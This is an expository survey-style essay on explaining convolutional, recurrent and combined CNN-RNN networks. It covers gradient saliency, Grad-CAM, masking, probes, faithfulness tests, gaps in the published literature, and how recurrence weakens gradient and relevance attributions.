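# Explaining recurrent networks and networks that combine convolutional and recurrent parts

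## How convolutional, recurrent and combined networks work, and what it means to explain them

Artificial neural networks turn an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training on examples sets the constants in these operations, called weights. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small learned filters over an image or signal and records where each pattern appears. A recurrent network (RNN) reads a sequence step by step and updates a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, using the same weights at each step. Many systems that label video, write captions, answer questions about pictures or read medical signals are combined networks (CNN-RNN), which have both convolutional and recurrent parts.

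The output of these networks doesn't include the reasons for it. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues report that VGG-16, a widely used convolutional image classifier, has 138 million weights and needs 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one small picture. That is too many for anyone to find the reason for a classification by reading through them. They add that a network with an internal state is even harder to analyze, because the state affects the decision in complex ways. Researchers built most early explanation methods for convolutional image classifiers, and how well those methods work on a network with a recurrent part depends a good deal on the arithmetic inside each part.

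### Convolutional layers and feature maps

A filter is a small grid of weights. The layer lays it over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, adds up the products, then shifts the filter and repeats. Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, compares the filter to a template, since the sum peaks where the patch matches the filter's own pattern. Write F^k for the weights of filter k, x for the input, c for its colour channels and β^k for a constant. The value at row i and column j is then

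$$A^k_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \beta^k + \sum_{p,q,c} F^k_{pqc}\; x_{i+p,\,j+q,\,c}\Big)$$

The values of one filter at all positions form its feature map, which shows where in the input the filter's pattern occurred and how strongly.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network with typical dimensions. The network takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, moving each filter two pixels at a time. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55. Later layers apply filters to the previous layer's maps. By projecting strong activations back to the pixels, Zeiler and Fergus found corners and edges in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth.

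By then there are 256 maps, each shrunk to 6 by 6, and the upper left cell of each still corresponds to the upper left of the picture. The next layer, which is "fully connected", puts the 6 × 6 × 256 values into one list of 9,216 numbers and computes each of its outputs from all of them, so from there on no number corresponds to a particular part of the picture.

### Recurrent layers and the LSTM

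The plain recurrent layer is a single line of algebra. In the notation of Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*,

$$h_t = g(W_{xh}x_t + W_{hh}h_{t-1} + b_h)$$

where x_t is the input at step t (a word, say, or a stretch of a heart trace), h_t is the hidden state, and g is a squashing function such as the hyperbolic tangent. The matrices W stay the same from step to step, so a network of fixed size can read a sequence of any length.

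Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. The error signal that training sends back from the last step to the first goes through the same kind of multiplication again and again, and tends to shrink to nothing or blow up. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) eases this with a second vector, the memory cell c_t, and with gates. A gate is a value between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal and so sets how much of it passes. Write u_t for the input x_t and the previous hidden state h_{t−1} joined end to end into one vector. With σ for the function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ for multiplying two vectors entry by entry, the three gates are

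$$f_t = \sigma(W_f u_t + b_f), \qquad i_t = \sigma(W_i u_t + b_i), \qquad o_t = \sigma(W_o u_t + b_o)$$

and the rest of the update is

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g u_t + b_g)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The vector g_t holds the candidate content for this step, and the input gate i_t sets how much of it enters the cell. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old content stays, where a value of 1 keeps everything and 0 erases it. The output gate o_t sets how much of the cell's content appears in the hidden state, which is an input to the next layer and to the gates at the next step.

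If one entry of the forget gate stays at 0.9 while the input gate is closed, the cell holds about 35 per cent of its old value after ten steps, compared with about 0.1 per cent if the entry stays at 0.5. Since the gates depend on the input, how long information lasts in the cell depends on the inputs that come after it.

The order of the entries in h_t is arbitrary. Shuffling the units, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The feature maps of a convolutional layer can also be reordered this way, but shuffling the positions within a map scrambles the picture. Much of the difficulty of explaining combined networks comes from this difference.

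### Three ways to combine them

The most common design for video runs a CNN on each frame and feeds the results to an RNN. Donahue and colleagues took a CNN already trained on 1.2 million photographs, kept the vector from its first fully connected layer for every frame, and fed these vectors in order to an LSTM, which predicted a label at each step. They averaged the label probabilities across steps to classify the clip. They tested this on UCF101, which has over 12,000 videos of 101 human actions, against a baseline that classified each frame separately and averaged the results. The LSTM raised accuracy only from 67.4 to 68.2 per cent on colour frames, but from 74.4 to 77.3 per cent on optical flow, which represents the motion between frames.

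The averages don't show how widely the change in accuracy varied between actions. Accuracy rose by about 41 points on boxing with a punching bag and by about 30 on the high jump, but fell by 14 on typing. Anyone explaining a decision of such a network therefore can't assume that the recurrent part did or didn't affect it.

To caption an image, Donahue and colleagues ran the CNN once. At every step, the LSTM received the resulting image vector and the previous word, and output the next word.

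Answering questions about pictures needs a different arrangement, because the question is itself a sequence. *VQA* (2015), which introduced the task of visual question answering together with a large dataset, describes a network with a CNN for the image and a two-layer LSTM for the question. Each part produces a vector of 1,024 numbers. The network multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and a small classifier uses the product to pick one of 1,000 common answers. The full network answered 57.8 per cent of open-ended questions correctly. The same LSTM without the image got 50.4 per cent, and the image without the question got 28.1 per cent, slightly worse than answering "yes" every time. So many of the correct answers needed nothing from the picture, and a heat map over the picture would look just as convincing for those answers.

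Other networks feed the image into the recurrent part. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) describes a network that attaches the CNN's image code to every word the LSTM reads. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey, lists further variants, including one that treats the image as the first and last "word" of the question. An explanation method that works backwards from the answer can reach the image without going through the LSTM if the two vectors are combined only at the end, but it has to go through the LSTM's gates if the image enters with every word.

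In the third design the recurrent update is itself a convolution. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional LSTM Network*, wanted to forecast rainfall from radar maps and objected that an ordinary LSTM encodes no spatial information in its transitions. Their ConvLSTM keeps the LSTM's equations but turns the input, the cell, the hidden state and the gates into stacks of grids, and replaces matrix multiplication with convolution (written ∗). With U_t for the input grids X_t and the previous state grids H_{t−1} stacked together, the updates become

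$$f_t = \sigma(W_f * U_t + P_f \odot C_{t-1} + b_f), \qquad i_t = \sigma(W_i * U_t + P_i \odot C_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$C_t = i_t \odot \tanh(W_g * U_t + b_g) + f_t \odot C_{t-1}$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o * U_t + P_o \odot C_t + b_o), \qquad H_t = o_t \odot \tanh(C_t)$$

The terms with P, another set of weights, feed the memory cell's value directly into each gate, as in a common LSTM variant. More importantly, the state at each place now depends only on the input and the earlier state at nearby places.

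Shi and colleagues compared an ordinary LSTM with ConvLSTMs on predicting the next ten frames of synthetic videos of two bouncing digits. The ordinary LSTM, with 143 million weights, had an error of 4,832 (cross-entropy per sequence, lower is better). A one-layer ConvLSTM with 13.5 million weights had an error of 3,888. A two-layer version did little better than the ordinary LSTM, at 4,783, when its state filters covered only a single cell, so that information could not move sideways from one step to the next. The design evidently works on moving objects because it allows this sideways movement. The movement also complicates any explanation, because the content of a cell at step t may have come from another cell. With 5 by 5 filters on the experiment's 16 by 16 grid, any cell can draw on any other within eight steps.

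### Explaining one decision

An explanation of a network can answer two questions. The first is why the network gave a particular output for a particular input. The usual answer is an attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The second is how the network computes its outputs in general, including what it stores, where it stores it, and how later steps use it. Attribution is the older and larger area of research, and most attribution methods start from a case in which each part's contribution is obvious.

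That case is the linear model, whose output is y = Σ w_i x_i + b. Feature i contributes w_i x_i, and the contributions add up to the output apart from the constant b. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out that even here the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes, differs from the contribution. The gradient for feature i is w_i for every input, whether or not the feature is present.

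Deep networks are not linear, but near any given input they behave roughly as if they were. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to define the gradient saliency map. Take the score y of the chosen class, work out its gradient with respect to every pixel by one backward pass through the network, and keep the largest size across the colour channels:

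$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ijc}} \right|$$

Bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. The method is cheap and applies to anything with a gradient, recurrent networks included. It is also noisy. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, fed VGG-16 successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient of the "barbell" score jumped about much faster than the score did. (Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, avoids the raw gradient by passing the output score itself back, layer by layer, under fixed sharing rules.)

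Grad-CAM stops the backward pass earlier, at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose that layer as the best compromise: its filters react to parts of objects, and its maps still have positions, which the fully connected layers then throw away. The method first gives each feature map k a weight, the gradient of the score averaged over the map's Z positions, and then adds up the maps with those weights:

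$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Setting the negative values to zero leaves only the places that count as evidence for the class. In VGG-16 the result is a 14 by 14 grid, in which each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. The grid is then stretched to the size of the photograph.

For some networks this is more than a heuristic. If the network averages its last feature maps over positions and computes its score as a weighted sum of those averages, the α_k are the network's own output weights, up to a constant factor. The map, before the cut-off, then splits the score exactly among the positions. This is no longer guaranteed if an LSTM sits between the feature maps and the output. The map then relies on what Selvaraju and colleagues describe as a partial linearization of everything downstream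 of the feature maps.

They nevertheless applied it to combined networks. For a captioning network made of VGG-16 and an LSTM, they took the gradient of the caption's log probability, and the resulting maps highlighted the kites and people the caption mentioned. The maps show only where in the image the evidence lay. The method reduces everything the LSTM did to one weight per feature map, so it doesn't show what the state held or which earlier word mattered.

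Applying the formula to the hidden state doesn't help either. If h_t replaces A, there are no positions to average over and nowhere to draw the result, since each unit yields a single number. One could line those numbers up along the time axis, but h_t at frame 40 is not a summary of frame 40, because it may hold information from frame 3. A ConvLSTM's hidden state does keep a grid, so the formula can be applied, but the information in a grid cell may have come from elsewhere in the grid.

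Input masking sidesteps the internals altogether. Cover part of the input, run the network again and record the drop in the score. If m marks the covered part, its relevance is

$$R_m = y(x) - y(x \odot (1-m))$$

Zeiler and Fergus masked parts of an image with a grey square. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball", as there was also a ball in the picture. Masking works on any network, recurrent or not, but it requires one run for every patch, and for video that means every patch of every frame. Grey squares are also unusual in photographs, so part of the drop in the network's score may come from the square itself rather than from what it hides. Samek, Montavon and colleagues mention filling the masked area with a plausible background as a remedy.

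### Explaining a mechanism

Another of Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, a photograph of a car, shows why attribution alone isn't enough. The strongest feature in the fifth layer was the lettering on the car, but the score for the correct class fell most when the square covered a wheel. A feature can be strongly present inside a network and still matter little to its output. Studying a mechanism therefore takes one tool to find which features are present and another to find which ones affect the output.

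The usual tool for finding what is present is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, freeze the trained network, record its activations h at some layer, and train a simple classifier to read a chosen fact from them:

$$\text{prediction} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Only the probe's weights W and biases b are trained. The network doesn't change, which is why probes have been compared to thermometers. On ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, a probe for the object's class was wrong 94 per cent of the time after the first block of layers and 31 per cent after the last, with almost unbroken improvement in between. No layer can add information about the picture that the previous layer lacked, so the improvement means the information became easier to extract.

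Probes suit recurrent networks because a probe doesn't need a grid. Training a probe on h_t at every step shows when a fact appears in h_t and when it fades. *LPASS* (2025) describes the same practice in large language models, where a probe after each layer predicts something known in advance, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

However, a probe's success is limited evidence of what a network has learned or uses. Alain and Bengio also put probes into a small digit classifier before training it, and the random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. With enough input values, a probe can even learn randomly assigned labels. The network's output may also not depend on the information a probe finds.

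Interventions on activations test directly whether a network uses a piece of information, which probes cannot do. The experimenter overwrites some internal values partway through a run and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. The new values may be zeros, averages, or values recorded while the network processed a different input, a variant known as activation patching. With an LSTM, one might copy the cell c_t from a clip of someone jumping into a run on a clip of someone typing, and see whether the label changes to jumping. If it does, the cell carried the information the decision needed. Interventions have the same weakness as the grey square, since a patched state may never arise in ordinary use. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the internal steps by which a trained network computes its output, relies heavily on both probes and interventions.

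### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be convincing but wrong about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its prediction. The paper's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction.

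Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people in user studies cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they knew how the model worked they would not need the explanation. Better performance by users doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlights on content words and would make better decisions, though every highlight was random.

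The evidence for Grad-CAM includes a test of faithfulness and a test of plausibility. In the first, Selvaraju and colleagues compared its maps with masking maps of the same image classifiers on 2,510 photographs. They found a modest rank correlation of 0.254, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. In the second, they took a visual question answering network with CNN and LSTM parts and compared its Grad-CAM maps with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. The correlation was 0.136. If the network had answered from the wrong part of the picture, a map that showed this accurately would have scored badly on the second test.

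Faithfulness and plausibility may often go together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between a faithfulness score and GPT-4o's plausibility ratings for language models' explanations of their own answers, but warns that the sample was small. This correlation is across models, so it does not help someone judge a single explanation.

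The standard way to test whether a heat map is faithful is erasure. Deleting the parts of the input with the highest scores should change the output, and deleting those with the lowest scores should not. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. They also expect every method to fail on some input, and ask for degrees of faithfulness, by task and by type of input, instead of a yes or no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such tests, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because different tests capture different aspects of it and their results vary across tasks and models.

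The independence assumption seems especially doubtful for networks with gates. Samek, Arras and colleagues show that a sum of separate contributions breaks down for the function f(x, y) = x · y, because near zero x and y matter only jointly. The visual question answering network above multiplies its image vector by its question vector. An LSTM also multiplies at every step, in the term f_t ⊙ c_{t−1}. For example, an early word may add information to the cell, and a later word may keep the forget gate open so that the information is retained. Removing either word changes the output, but the multiplication doesn't determine how to divide the credit between them.

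## What surveys of the literature show about the gap

By 2019, survey authors had noted that researchers had done much less to explain recurrent networks than convolutional ones. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 works on explaining machine learning models and wrote that few contributions dealt with recurrent networks. Their section on recurrent networks describes six works, and their section on convolutional networks about twenty.

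Only three of the six works explain a trained network without changing it. One extends layer-wise relevance propagation to gates, one identifies LSTM cells with an interpretable role, and one trains decision trees to imitate an LSTM. The other three introduce new recurrent networks meant to be easier to interpret, so there were few ways to explain a particular output of an already trained LSTM. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues suggest that the difference exists because people are good at understanding visual data, which makes CNNs easier to explain than other models.

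Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include combined networks in their survey as tools for producing explanations. They mention one network that captions pictures and another that captions videos as ways to generate a textual explanation of what an image contains. They don't address how to explain the captioning networks themselves in that discussion.

### Counts for text, time series and video

Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, reviewed only work on deep networks that process sequences, because most interpretability research had been about images. They counted 29 studies on text, 24 on time series, 13 on discrete sequences such as medical codes, and only one on video, which surprised them given how widely researchers use deep learning for video. The video study they describe visualizes the filters of a purely convolutional network, so it doesn't deal with recurrence.

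These counts are by type of data, so the figures of 24 and 13 overstate how much work there was on recurrent networks. Several of the time-series studies, and the work on DNA sequences, instead explain CNNs that slide their filters along the sequence.

The shortage of time-series methods also affects combined networks. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (2019) rules out explaining a video classifier in two parts, with an image method for the frames and a time-series method for their order, on the grounds that no good time-series method existed.

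*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) gives a more detailed breakdown in a table of 31 methods. Thirteen are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a network after training, and none of these is specific to recurrent networks. Eight work on only one kind of network, which is the CNN according to the text, and the table marks the other five as usable on any model.

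Researchers usually explain recurrent networks with attention, an extra layer that gives each time step a weight and passes on the weighted sum of the hidden states. They read the weights as importance scores. Ten of the 31 methods rely on attention, and at least six of those involve recurrent or combined networks. Shickel and Rashidi point out that attention requires a change to the model. A hospital with an LSTM trained without attention would have to train a new network, and the explanations would apply to that network instead of the one already in use.

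Researchers also tested the attention methods much less often. According to the table, nine of the thirteen post-hoc methods had their explanations evaluated in some way, compared with one of the ten attention methods. One of the nine untested attention methods is part of a network that combines a CNN and an LSTM to predict the genotype of a brain tumour from a series of MRI scans. Its attention weights indicate which moments and variables mattered, but the table records no check that they did. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and I think it matters more than the number of methods because an untested explanation is of little use to a doctor.

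Medical researchers were in much the same position a year later. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022) describes RNNs as generally the best choice for time series, yet almost all the methods it lists for explaining CNNs on such data come from computer vision. Rojat and colleagues also found a lack of methods designed for CNNs that process time series. Part of the gap therefore comes from the type of data rather than the architecture, since even a CNN with no recurrent part is harder to explain when it processes heart traces than when it processes photographs.

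### Reviews of multimodal networks

Many combined networks take several kinds of input, or modalities, so reviews of multimodal networks ought to cover them. In *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets*, Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha (2021) wrote that earlier surveys had dealt with one modality at a time. They described Grad-CAM's maps as the common way to interpret multimodal results, but objected that the maps don't show whether the model used the correct region to answer a question.

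Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, sort the literature by task. They cite 26 works on visual question answering, nine on captioning, four on recognizing human activities, three on computer-aided diagnosis and one on classifying sleep. Of the about twenty data sets they list for developing and testing explanations, three contain video and none contains heart traces or similar signals.

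These reviews also list the main challenges of the area, such as finding which modality had the most influence, which features mattered within each, and how the network fused them. The list doesn't include finding what a network retains from earlier steps. A review organized by modality can easily leave this out, because it treats an LSTM that processes a question simply as the part that handles text. The reviews cover combined networks well but rarely treat their recurrence as a problem in its own right.

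### What the counts leave out

None of these surveys compares its counts with the number of models in use. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe roughly three times as many works on CNNs as on RNNs, but that ratio would be proportionate if people were using three times as many CNNs. Counting papers also gives a careful test of a method the same weight as a paper that shows only one heat map.

The shortage looks much smaller in research on language. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount that in 2015 and 2016 researchers inspected individual units of recurrent networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, line lengths, brackets or negation. Researchers then turned to linear probes, and between 2016 and 2019 they built a large catalogue of the linguistic information in networks' activations. Many of these networks were LSTMs, then the standard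 design for language. The 29 text studies that Shickel and Rashidi counted are consistent with this history.

Work on the internals of recurrent networks is older than the modern work on CNNs. Barez and colleagues trace it to Elman, who in 1991 plotted the path of a small recurrent network's hidden state as it read a sentence word by word. In 1992 and 1996, Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks. Such an automaton is a list of states with a rule for which state follows each input symbol, so it describes a whole mechanism rather than just one decision. Zeiler and Fergus published their pictures of CNN features about two decades later.

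Reviewers could also miss work outside their own area. Shahroudnejad wrote in 2021 that no review had covered the understanding of RNNs, although Shickel and Rashidi had published one the year before. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers in language and in computer vision often treated related work on network internals as separate lines of research. So when a survey author writes that little work exists, this may partly reflect where that author looked.

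The surveys indicate that the gap varies widely by field. It was narrow for LSTMs that process text. For time series, researchers relied mostly on attention layers, which they seldom tested. They had almost no methods for explaining video classifiers that combine convolutional and recurrent parts.

### The move to transformers

Since 2017 much of the field has moved to the transformer, which uses attention to connect all positions of a sequence directly and carries no hidden state from step to step. *A Review of Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, An and colleagues, 2024) divides the history of multimodal explanation into eras. It places the combination of CNNs and RNNs in 2010 to 2016, followed by an era defined by transformers and then one defined by large language models.

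Sun and colleagues also compare their review with 29 others from 2021 to 2024 and give the main theme of each. Four are about large language models, two about vision transformers (which apply the same design to images), one about generative AI and one about time series. None of the 29 has recurrent or convolutional networks as its main theme.

Researchers have applied tools for explaining CNNs to vision transformers. Wall, Wang and colleagues searched more than 550 papers and identified 175 that use Grad-CAM or a closely related method on vision transformers. They point out that these networks lack the kind of feature maps the method relies on. Earlier researchers had applied image methods to time series in much the same way.

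Mechanistic interpretability research also usually studies transformers. Barez and colleagues include the transformer's computation among the foundations of the subject, and list transferability beyond transformers among its open problems. CNNs and RNNs are no longer at the centre of the field, as they were in 2019, but there are still more of the older tools for CNNs than for RNNs.

### Five proposed causes

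Five possible causes of the gap are specific enough to check against evidence. More than one can be true, and their importance may differ between fields.

1. People read images more easily than signals or hidden states. Anyone can see whether a heat map covers the dog in a photograph, but judging a highlighted stretch of a heart trace takes training, and a hidden state has no natural picture at all. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give this reason for the progress on CNNs. Rojat and colleagues add that even domain experts find it hard to judge explanations of time series by eye. The large number of studies on text fits this account, since text is easy to read. The near absence of studies on video doesn't, because anyone can watch a clip.

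2. Researchers who worked on images shared a few pretrained networks. Two groups that both explain VGG-16 can compare their results directly. The attention studies in Rojat and colleagues' survey instead cover the temperature of metal from a blast furnace, human movement, deaths in intensive care and brain tumours, each with a network built for the purpose. Time-series researchers did have a shared collection of more than 80 data sets, but shared data still leaves each group to train its own network. If this cause matters, explanation methods should have advanced faster wherever a recurrent network was publicly available and widely used.

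3. Recurrence weakens the mathematics of attribution. The score of an early input may fade, or end up on the wrong input, on its way back through the steps and gates. This can't account for the whole gap. Some methods, such as LIME, only vary the input, observe the output and fit a simple model to the results, so they never pass through the gates. Shickel and Rashidi saw no theoretical obstacle to using LIME on sequences, yet in 2020 they found no demonstration of it.

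4. Explanation software assumed a single feed-forward path, in which data passes once through a fixed stack of layers. Some early methods have this assumption built in. Deconvolution runs a CNN's layers in exactly reversed order, and class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, needs a particular arrangement of the final layers. A loop, or a second branch that reads a question, has no obvious place in such a program. Of the ten open-source packages that Shickel and Rashidi list, one is for transformers and none is specifically for recurrent networks. That is thin evidence, since a general package may handle an LSTM perfectly well.

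5. The field left RNNs before their tools matured. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched the Scopus database for publications on explainable AI and found that interest spread widely only from 2017, the year the transformer appeared. Arras and colleagues published their extension of layer-wise relevance propagation to LSTMs that same year, and a method for splitting an LSTM's output among phrases followed in 2018. By then, on Sun and colleagues' dating, the era of combined CNN-RNN networks was over. The timing fits language and captioning much better than medicine, where RNNs were still a leading choice for time series in 2022 and researchers had every reason to go on improving the tools.

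## What recurrence does to gradients and relevance scores

One proposed cause of the gap is that recurrence makes the mathematics of attribution less reliable. A few small examples are enough to examine this, because the problems come from operations that a recurrent network repeats at every step.

### The product of Jacobians

A gradient saliency map scores each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Suppose a network reads the inputs x_1 to x_T and computes its score y from the last hidden state, h_T. The input x_t can affect y only by changing h_t, which changes h_{t+1}, and so on up to h_T. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along this path:

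$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_T}\; J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}, \qquad J_k = \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}$$

The Jacobian matrix J_k measures how much each unit of h_k changes when a unit of h_{k−1} changes slightly. In a plain recurrent layer with hyperbolic tangent (tanh) activation, J_k is the weight matrix W_hh with each row multiplied by the slope of tanh at the corresponding unit, 1 − h_k². In a 50-step sequence, the path from the tenth input to the output passes through 40 of these matrices, while the path from the last input passes through none.

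*Towards Non-saturating Recurrent Units for Modelling Long-term Dependencies* (2019) explains that both parts of J_k can shrink the gradient. The weights may be small, and the slope of tanh falls from 1 towards 0 as a unit approaches 1 or −1. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) gives a bound on the combined effect. If W_hh multiplies the length of any vector by at most s, and the slope is at most γ, then n steps multiply the gradient's length by at most (sγ)^n. For tanh, γ is 1, so with s = 0.9 at most 1.5 per cent of the gradient remains after 40 steps. The gradient can explode only if sγ is above 1, and even then it may not, because saturated units can still shrink it.

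When the network runs forwards, the same product, J_T ⋯ J_{t+1}, multiplies a small difference in h_t to give the difference at step T. *Gradient Flossing* (2023) expresses this with Lyapunov exponents, the long-run averages of the logarithms of the stretching factors. A negative exponent means that, in the corresponding direction, nearby states draw together as the network runs and the gradient vanishes exponentially. So a vanished gradient shows that small disturbances die out, but not that the network has lost the information.

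In a combined network, the gradient for a video frame passes through this product before it enters the CNN, so the whole heat map of an early frame dims. Grad-CAM maps dim too, because their weights are averages of the gradient. Rescaling each frame's map to its own maximum would hide the fading but make it impossible to compare frames.

One direction also tends to dominate a long product of matrices. If the slowest-shrinking component of the state keeps 0.9 of its length per step and the next slowest keeps 0.7, then after 20 steps the second is less than 1 per cent as long as the first. Gradients that far back all lie along nearly the same line, whichever class the user asks about. The saliency maps of an early frame for "jumping" and "typing" would then look almost identical apart from their brightness.

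### Forgetting and storing

Consider first a leaky sum, a recurrent network with one unit and no squashing function:

$$h_t = f\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

After 40 steps, the first input has weight f^39 in the state, which is about 0.016 for f = 0.9 and 0.68 for f = 0.99. The gradient of the final state with respect to the first input is exactly this weight, and removing that input changes the final state by the weight times the input. The gradient at f = 0.9 is small because the state retains little of the early inputs, so a saliency map that fades towards the start of the sequence is correct.

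Now consider a latch, which has one unit, a squashing function and a stronger connection to itself:

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

The state starts at 0. At step 1 a pulse of 2 arrives, and every later input is 0. The pulse sets the state to 0.96, and the state stays near that value indefinitely because h = tanh(2h) has a solution there. Without the pulse, the state would have stayed at 0, so the final state depends entirely on the pulse.

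Removing the pulse would change the state by 0.96, but the gradient with respect to the pulse is almost zero. When the state is near 0.96, the slope 2(1 − h²) is about 0.17, so each later step multiplies the gradient by about 0.17, and ten steps multiply it by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. The pulse also pushes tanh into its flat part, which lowers the gradient to about 10⁻⁹. Some methods multiply the gradient by the size of the pulse, which gives a score of about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

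Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that this is a general problem. To store one bit reliably, a network must keep it despite small disturbances. If noise moves the latch from 0.96 to 0.91, the next step brings it back to 0.95. An update that pulls nearby states together must have a Jacobian that shrinks small differences, and a product of such Jacobians vanishes exponentially. The gradient disappears faster the more firmly the network holds the bit. Bengio and colleagues were concerned with training, where this leaves almost no signal that the early input mattered. A gradient explanation of the trained network uses the same derivatives, so it also gives almost no sign of the early input's importance. Ismail and colleagues studied this fading in LSTMs in 2019 under the name vanishing saliency.

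*Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) argues that keeping information and avoiding vanishing gradients are related but distinct, and that the difference depends on attractors, the states towards which a network settles. Telling a latch from a leaky sum requires the steepest slope of the update anywhere, not just the slope at the current state. In the leaky sum, the slope is f everywhere. If f is below 1, any two starting states converge, and the network eventually loses whatever distinguished them. In the latch, the slope is 0.17 near 0.96 but 2 at 0. The steep region separates two attractors, at 0.96 and −0.96, and the network can store a bit by staying at one or the other. The gradient depends only on slopes along the path the network took, so it can't distinguish these cases.

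*Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012) notes that the gradient correctly measures the effect of an infinitely small change, whereas a training step is finite. The same limitation applies here because removing a pulse is also a finite change. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a line from an empty input to the real one, recovers the full 0.96 in principle. But nearly all of the gradient in this example lies at pulses smaller than 0.01, where the state is just leaving 0. An average over the midpoints of fifty equal intervals between 0 and 2 misses that region and gives about 0.001.

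An LSTM can escape the dilemma, but only partly. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate closed, the memory cell copies itself from step to step with a slope of exactly 1, so the gradient along that path survives. The cell keeps its content because the closed gate blocks disturbances, but it doesn't repair errors. A trained LSTM can also use its hidden state as a latch, so an early gap in its saliency map remains ambiguous. Masking the early input and rerunning the network would show whether the network uses that input, provided no other input carries the same information.

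### Relevance through linear layers

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) uses the example of a woman with two part-time jobs to explain how layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a score. The jobs pay her 600 and 400 before tax, and she takes home 800. It is natural to attribute 480 of the 800 to the first job and 320 to the second, even if the tax isn't proportional to income.

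For a layer that computes z_j as a weighted sum of inputs a_i plus a constant b_j, and that has already received the relevance R_j at each output, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\, w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$$

Each input gets a share of R_j proportional to its contribution to z_j. The small number ε keeps the denominator away from zero. LRP passes relevance through tanh unchanged. The input scores add up to the output, apart from what the constants b_j and ε absorb.

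This works well on the latch. All later inputs are 0, so all the relevance goes back to the previous state at every step, and the pulse receives the full 0.96. The flat slope of tanh doesn't matter, because LRP doesn't use it.

The result is less clear if every later input is 0.1. These inputs take about 5 per cent of the relevance at each step, which leaves the pulse with about 60 per cent after ten steps. But removing the pulse now barely changes the state, because the later inputs alone would have driven it from 0 to the same value. Removing the later inputs changes the state by less than 0.01. Either the pulse or the later inputs would have been enough to produce the state, so there is no single right answer to how much each contributed.

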